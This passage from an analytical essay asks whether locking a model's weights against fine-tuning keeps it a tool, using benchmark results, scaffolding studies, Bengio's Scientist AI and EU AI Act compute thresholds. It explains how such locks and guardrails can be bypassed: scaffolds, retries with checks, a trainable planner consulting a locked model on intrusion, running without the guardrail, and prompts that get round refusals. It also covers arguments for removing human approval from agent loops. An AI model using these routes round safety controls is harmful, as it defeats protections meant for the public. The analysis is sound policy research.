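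The scaffold's share has the same limitation. Every scaffold in these studies lets the model act and shows it the results. Without that, even the best model would fail every task that involves changing files, but because all the scaffolds provide it, it accounts for none of the variance between them. An 8% share for scaffolds therefore means only that the available scaffolds differ less than the available models. It doesn't measure how much ability a model would lose without a scaffold.

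### An experiment that would measure the effect of post-training

The missing experiment would test a base model and its post-trained version in both a weak and a strong scaffold. Call the four scores B_weak, B_strong, P_weak and P_strong, with B for the base model and P for the post-trained one. Three comparisons would then be useful:

- **What the scaffold adds to the base model:** B_strong − B_weak
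- **What post-training adds in a good scaffold:** P_strong − B_strong
- **The interaction:** (P_strong − P_weak) − (B_strong − B_weak)

For a locked base model, the most important difference is P_strong − B_strong, which measures what post-training would add once the user had built a good scaffold. A positive interaction would mean that the post-trained model benefits more from a better scaffold than the base model does.

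Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) show in *DCAS* why all four scores are needed. They tested open models before and after other groups had fine-tuned them as software agents. The table gives the SWE-bench Verified scores for one model before and after fine-tuning. The OpenHands scores were published previously, and the fine-tuning used trajectories from OpenHands.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
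|---|---|---|
| Before agent fine-tuning | 14.0% | 25.2% |
| After agent fine-tuning | 20.4% | 49.7% |

Changing only the scaffold adds 11.2 points, and changing only the weights adds 6.4. Doing both adds 35.7 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The scaffold accounts for 31% of the total gain if we count its contribution before the training's, and 82% if we count it after. Both figures are correct, but averaging them would hide that about half the gain comes only from making both changes together.

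Thangarajah and colleagues call the original models "untrained base models", but this one is the Instruct version, which Qwen had already post-trained to follow instructions. Their table therefore measures the effect of additional agent training. It can't show how a model with only pretraining would do.

*PostTrainBench* tests true base models, but not in an agent loop. Across tests that include school mathematics and science questions, these models averaged 7.5% with no examples and 18.1% with a few solved examples in the prompt. The versions post-trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1%. The examples closed about a quarter of the gap, but most of the tasks were much shorter than an agent's.

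Qin and colleagues came closer with their adapted scaffold for base models. The Qwen base model's scores with the worst and best log formats roughly correspond to B_weak and B_strong. However, they had no score for the post-trained version in a scaffold improved as carefully.

A convincing version of the experiment would need several precautions:

- **Known training:** The base weights should come from before the developer added instruction data or agent trajectories, as Arcee's TrueBase does for instruction data. Testing both a conversation model and an agent-trained model from the same weights would separate the two kinds of post-training.
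- **Equal effort on the scaffolds:** Each version should have its own strong scaffold, developed on separate practice tasks with the same search budget. A log that suits a base model may be a poor format for a model trained on conversations.
- **A usable weak scaffold:** It could have only a loop and a shell, but the model must be able to write commands that the software recognises. Otherwise the experiment would mainly measure formatting errors.
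- **No borrowed work:** A post-trained model should not start the task for the base model or write its demonstrations, unless the researchers measure that help separately.
- **Equal budgets:** Every agent should have the same limits on tokens and time, with results reported at several limits.

The tasks would have to be new to all the models and range from a few steps to hundreds, since small differences in reliability add up over long jobs. Several hundred tasks would be needed. Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks would detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time, while 45 would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time. Each agent should also attempt every task many times, so that pass@k can help to show whether post-training drew out abilities the model already had or added new ones.

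The result would apply only to the scaffolds researchers had built so far. Someone might later find a better scaffold for the base model, as Qin and colleagues did when they changed the format of its record. With that scaffold, the base model would achieve some of the improvement that had been attributed to post-training.

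## What blocking weight updates prevents and what it does not

The case for keeping a model a tool by locking its weights comes down to a short argument:

1. The released model is not an agent.
2. Making it into an agent requires changing its weights.
3. The lock stops anyone from changing the weights to useful effect.
4. So the model will remain a tool.

Methods that block weight updates are often designed for purposes other than preventing agency. Wang and colleagues proposed Private Mask Pre-Training to stop others from cheaply adapting a model that was expensive to develop, and from retraining it on violent or extremist material. Preventing agency is another use for the same technique.

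The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. No published lock yet makes the third one true, since the existing ones only weaken or slow training, and mostly on small models. Even if someone builds a lock that does, the argument still depends on what "agent" means. If an agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, a file of weights is not an agent, however it was trained. It becomes part of one when software runs it in a loop, which changes no weights, so the second premise is false. If "agent" instead means a model trained to act, the second premise is true almost by definition, but the conclusion is then only that nobody will train this model to act. People could still use it to build an agent in the first sense.

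### What a scaffold can do with each kind of model

The practical question is how good that agent would be. The answer varies with the training the model had before the freeze.

| Frozen model | What a scaffold can do with it | What blocked training would withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Fix some software bugs: 34–38% of SWE-bench Verified for the best recent models, with a suitable log format and borrowed opening steps, but about 7% for the weakest | Dependable habits of finishing and of trying again after a failed test. Light fine-tuning more than doubled the weakest models' scores but added only about three points for two stronger ones |
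| Conversation model | Do short, familiar jobs fairly well: GPT-4o completed 66% of ordinary AppWorld chores with two well-chosen examples, compared with 35% with none | Practice at long jobs. Agent training took Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold |
| Agent-trained model | Almost everything that current agents do | Specialisation, and a closer fit between model and scaffold, worth 10 to 14 points in one small experiment |

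The claim that agency requires new weights is plainly false for models already trained as agents. For conversation models, it is false for short tasks and closer to true for long, varied ones. The claim is harder to judge for base models because many recent ones were already trained on records of agents at work. Before its developers trained it on any such records, one base model fixed 10% of the bugs, even with the borrowed steps.

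The conversation model matters most here, because a developer who wants to give the public a useful tool is unlikely to release only a base model, which most people would find hard to use. But the post-training that makes a model follow a user's instructions also makes it follow instructions from a scaffold.

### A lock that only makes agents worse

A defender of locks can accept all this and still argue that a lock doesn't have to prevent every agent. It could be worth having if it kept agents unreliable, expensive or limited to short tasks.

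The evidence supports much of this. Small differences in reliability per step become large ones over a hundred steps, and training is the best way known to improve every step at once. Substitutes for training also cost money. A specialised scaffold let an untrained Qwen model nearly match a trained one, but on spreadsheet tasks the untrained model read more than twice as much text. Somebody also has to build the scaffold, though only once.

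How much protection blocking weight updates gives depends on how much each failure hurts the user. A company that wants an agent to issue refunds has to pay for every wrong refund, so a success rate of 60% may be useless to it. Someone sending fraudulent messages to thousands of strangers loses little when most of them fail. An unreliable agent may be good enough for that kind of misuse, and blocking weight updates would mainly hinder legitimate users. It gives more protection against an attack that has to stay hidden, such as a long intrusion into a company's network, where one clumsy step could alert the defenders.

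The protection also depends on what else people can download. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two open models without such locks, each solved more than 95% of the software tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Locking a weaker model would not stop anyone from building a coding agent, because they would use one of these instead. A lock is most useful on a model that does something important better than every trainable alternative, and it stays that useful only until an alternative catches up.

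### Checks and retries

If software can recognise a correct result, retries make up for some of an agent's unreliability. Retries help far more if the software can also check the work along the way. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently of the others. The table shows the average number of steps an agent would need to finish the job, including steps in failed attempts. In the last column, software checks the work after every ten steps and returns to the last good version if it finds a mistake.

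| Success per step | Check only at the end | Check every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | about 2,100 steps | about 136 steps |
| 99.5% | about 165 steps | about 105 steps |

The less reliable model needs almost 13 times as many steps as the more reliable one if the work is checked only at the end, but only 30% more if it is checked regularly. A programmer who divides a job into parts and tests each one could therefore get much of the benefit of training even when weight updates are blocked.

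In real tasks, failures are not independent, and a model fails some tasks every time. An agent can easily restore the last good version of its code, but it cannot undo sending an email. Many jobs, such as negotiating a contract or deciding which of two conflicting reports to believe, also have no automatic check. Blocking weight updates would therefore offer the least protection in programming, mathematics and other work that software can check, including some kinds of hacking.

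### A trainable model as the planner

An agent builder can also give the parts of the job that the locked model does badly to a second, trainable model. The trainable model chooses each step and queries the locked model when needed. In a software repair, the trainable model might read files, run tests and decide when to stop. When it can't explain an error, it sends the error and the relevant code to the locked model for diagnosis.

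If φ stands for the planner's weights and θ for the locked ones, each cycle computes

(r_t, a_t) ~ p_φ( · | q, h_{t−1}), and, when a_t is a question for the locked model, o_t ~ p_θ( · | a_t).

The locked model's answer, o_t, is another observation, like the output of a command. Reinforcement learning on the whole task can then adjust φ, and so improve the planner's choice of questions, without sending any gradient through θ. Each call to the locked model is ordinary use, as its developer intended.

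This arrangement works only if the planner can recognise when it needs help and judge whether the answer is any good. A weak agent may lose track of the job even with good advice, while a strong one gains only the locked model's knowledge or skill in a particular field. That knowledge or skill might still be what makes the combination dangerous, for instance if a small model that is good at operating software could consult a locked model that knows far more about breaking into it.

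Shalev and colleagues' note-writer and *ActICL*'s example-selector also paired a trained model with a frozen one. Neither used the frozen model as an adviser, so the size of the benefit from doing so is unknown.

### Whether agency belongs to the model or the system

These designs make it hard to say which part is the agent. Philosophers and AI researchers asked a similar question about language models before anyone tried to lock their weights.

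Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model as a whole is not an agent but can imitate one when the context calls for it. To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of statements, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article had a single author and contained ten statements. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote them.

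The articles the network generated did not express one consistent view. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author and 36% only an O-type author. But partway through an article, the network's internal state predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average value for A-type articles, the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time. It had learned to write as each type of author because this helped it predict the next statement.

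Real models behave similarly to the toy encyclopedia example. In one study that Andreas discusses, language models answered about 38% of a set of misleading questions truthfully when given an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained the answers. So when a text describes someone with a goal, a model can continue it as that person might, and freezing the model's weights does not remove this ability.

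Andreas also thought that the language models of 2022 lacked much of what a robust agent needs, including ways to form long-term memories and solve planning problems. Scaffolds have since supplied long-term memory but have helped less with planning, which still depends heavily on the model.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put more weight on the surrounding software in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They describe a language agent as a language model plus text files that serve as its beliefs, desires and plans, and a program that determines how the model uses them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that other researchers populated with characters run by GPT-3.5. One character, Sam Moore, began the day with the goal of running in a local election. The program recorded his conversations in a file, had the model pick out the important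 ones, and used them to revise his plans. By evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

Sam's goal and memories were in the files, while the skill to write a convincing speech was in GPT-3.5's weights. Replacing GPT-3.5 with another model would have left Sam running for office, whereas replacing the files would have made GPT-3.5 play someone else with a different goal. Blocking weight updates prevents changes only to what is in the weights. The division is less clear in models trained as agents, because training also gives them habits, such as continuing until the tests pass, that remain when the files change.

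Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design makes agents safer than ones trained by reinforcement learning, because people can state the goals in plain language and read the plans. The weights don't change while the agent runs, so a model with a secret long-term plan would have to store it in files that people can inspect. If they are right, a lock might help by pushing agent developers away from training and towards more readable designs, a benefit its defenders rarely mention.

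Their argument is about AI escaping human control, though, and they set aside deliberate misuse. They also assume that the model has no information that its output is driving an agent. Current scaffolds usually provide plenty of this information by giving the model a list of tools and describing the job.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if a model starts as a tool, its users may not want to keep it that way. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who compared a safe AI to Google Maps, which finds the best route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and also carry it out. Karnofsky was optimistic because programmers could easily leave out the step of carrying out the action. If the model is released openly, however, anyone who downloads it can add that step.

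Gwern gives two reasons why people would let an AI act on its own. The first is economic. If a person's approval takes up half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As AI improves, the person accounts for more of the delay, so the reward for removing them grows. The second is that people tend to want a result, such as arriving at a destination, rather than advice, such as directions for getting there.

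The other reason is that acting can make an AI more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem can learn more than one that passively receives examples. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict people's moves and then became far stronger by playing against itself.

The economic pressure to turn tools into agents applies fully to a locked model, since removing the person from the loop requires only software. But much of the gain in intelligence comes from training on the results of actions, which a lock would block. A scaffold can record those results and show them to the model, but on the evidence so far this is a weaker way to learn. Gwern's argument therefore suggests that people will try to turn locked tools into agents, and that these agents will usually be worse than trained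 ones.

### How Bengio and colleagues approach the problem

Bengio and colleagues have a similar difficulty with their Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, and argue that an AI lacking any one of these would avoid most of the danger of losing control. In their view, a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but someone can still use it to pursue a goal by writing that goal into the prompt at each step.

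The Scientist AI design goes further than freezing a language model. The system would take a question X and a possible answer Y, and return the probability that Y is true given X. It would be designed to model the world rather than imitate what people write, because imitating people can also mean imitating their goals. It would keep no memory between questions, so asking the same thing twice would give the same result.

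Even so, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user could repeatedly ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, have other software do it, and include the results in the next question. In the notation of the agent loop, the software would choose

a_t = argmax_a P(an agent with goal G would do a | h_{t−1}),

which means the action that such an agent would most probably take, given the record so far. Every answer could be honest and free of any hidden aim, and the system as a whole would still pursue G.

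As a remedy, they propose a guardrail. Another copy of Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a question or answer could lead to harm, and block it if that probability was above a set limit. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it was checking. They add that technical measures alone can't remove these risks, and also call for laws, regulation and international treaties.

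With an open release, people can run the model without the guardrail, and locking the weights doesn't change that.

A developer could instead put some of the protection into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests before locking it. The lock would then keep people from removing the refusals by fine-tuning, which is one of the main ways to misuse an open model. People could still look for prompts that get around the refusals. Training a model to refuse to be part of an agent would be much harder, because each step can look like an ordinary request.

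### Filtering the training data and testing before release

Developers who want a model to be bad at acting as an agent can intervene earlier, by leaving records of agents at work out of its training data. Qin and colleagues' model fixed far more bugs after its developers added such records, though they also began training it on longer texts.

Together, filtering and locking could produce a model that had little practice as an agent and could not easily get more. Filtering alone is easy to undo, because modest amounts of the right data can teach a model a lot about using tools. Locking alone preserves whatever the model already knows, including how to act as an agent.

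But filtering wouldn't remove the ability that Andreas describes. Letters, manuals and novels are full of people pursuing goals, and a model has to learn from such text to be useful. Filtering would mostly remove familiarity with tools, command logs and recovery from errors, and a user could restore some of that with worked examples in the prompt.

Developers could also test how well a model works as an agent before they release it. Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. A fair test of a model meant to remain a tool would also include worked examples, a scaffold designed for the task and a trainable planner. A poor score in one basic loop would be weak evidence that the model was safe to publish. Developers would need to leave some margin, because people will keep improving scaffolds after the release.

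Gundlach and colleagues suggest that companies may need to protect their scaffolds as carefully as their weights, because a leaked scaffold that worked well with many models could improve all of them at once. Such protection could matter for unusually good scaffolds in the future, but the basic loop is already public.

### Rules for the finished system

Other measures restrict what an agent can do, and they work equally well whether its abilities come from scaffolding or training. A bank can require a person to approve large payments, a company can let its agent read customer records but not change them, and a website can limit what automated accounts may do. But each organisation has to adopt such measures itself, and an attacker can look for one that hasn't.

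Laws can also address the finished system, the model or both. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems built from them. Someone who changes a general-purpose model may become the legal provider of the new version, with duties such as documenting it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

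This threshold is very high. The European Commission estimates training compute for many language models as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. One of its examples has 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens. To pass a third of the original compute, someone would have to train it on more than 12 trillion further tokens. By comparison, the agent skills that greatly improved tool use in Sun and colleagues' experiment came to about 348 million tokens. Most training for agency would therefore fall far below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

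The computing used for scaffolding would not count. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which scaffolding does not do. For models with systemic risk, they also count computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the generation of private training data. But this broader definition still concerns training, and the Act refers to work done before deployment.

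Counting a scaffold's compute toward the threshold would make little difference. Running a model takes roughly 2 × P operations per token, about a third of what training takes. To reach the threshold only by running the model, someone would have to process as many tokens as the developer used to train it. In the Commission's example, that is 36 trillion tokens, or about 70 million spreadsheet tasks at the number of tokens per task that the untrained Qwen agent used in its specialised scaffold.

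A scaffold doesn't modify the model, so even a much lower compute threshold wouldn't cover it. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and says its approach may change. The one-third figure is only indicative, so a modification that uses little compute but has large effects could in principle still count. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

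The law can still apply to scaffolded agents. Someone who builds a model into a system and puts it on the EU market, or into service there, may be the provider of that system and have to follow the rules for AI systems. Many of those rules depend on what the system is for, such as hiring or controlling critical infrastructure, rather than on how the builder made it capable. For an agent built around frozen weights, regulating the system and its use is better than regulating changes to the model. This approach will do less to stop someone who secretly runs a scaffold at home to commit fraud, because that person is unlikely to register as a provider.

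A lock could also complicate the publisher's legal position. The Act exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model freely. The European Commission describes modification as a right to make alterations without payment or other restrictions. A publisher could grant that right in the licence while designing the weights so that most alterations were useless. The definition was written with licences in mind, and it is unclear whether such a release would qualify.
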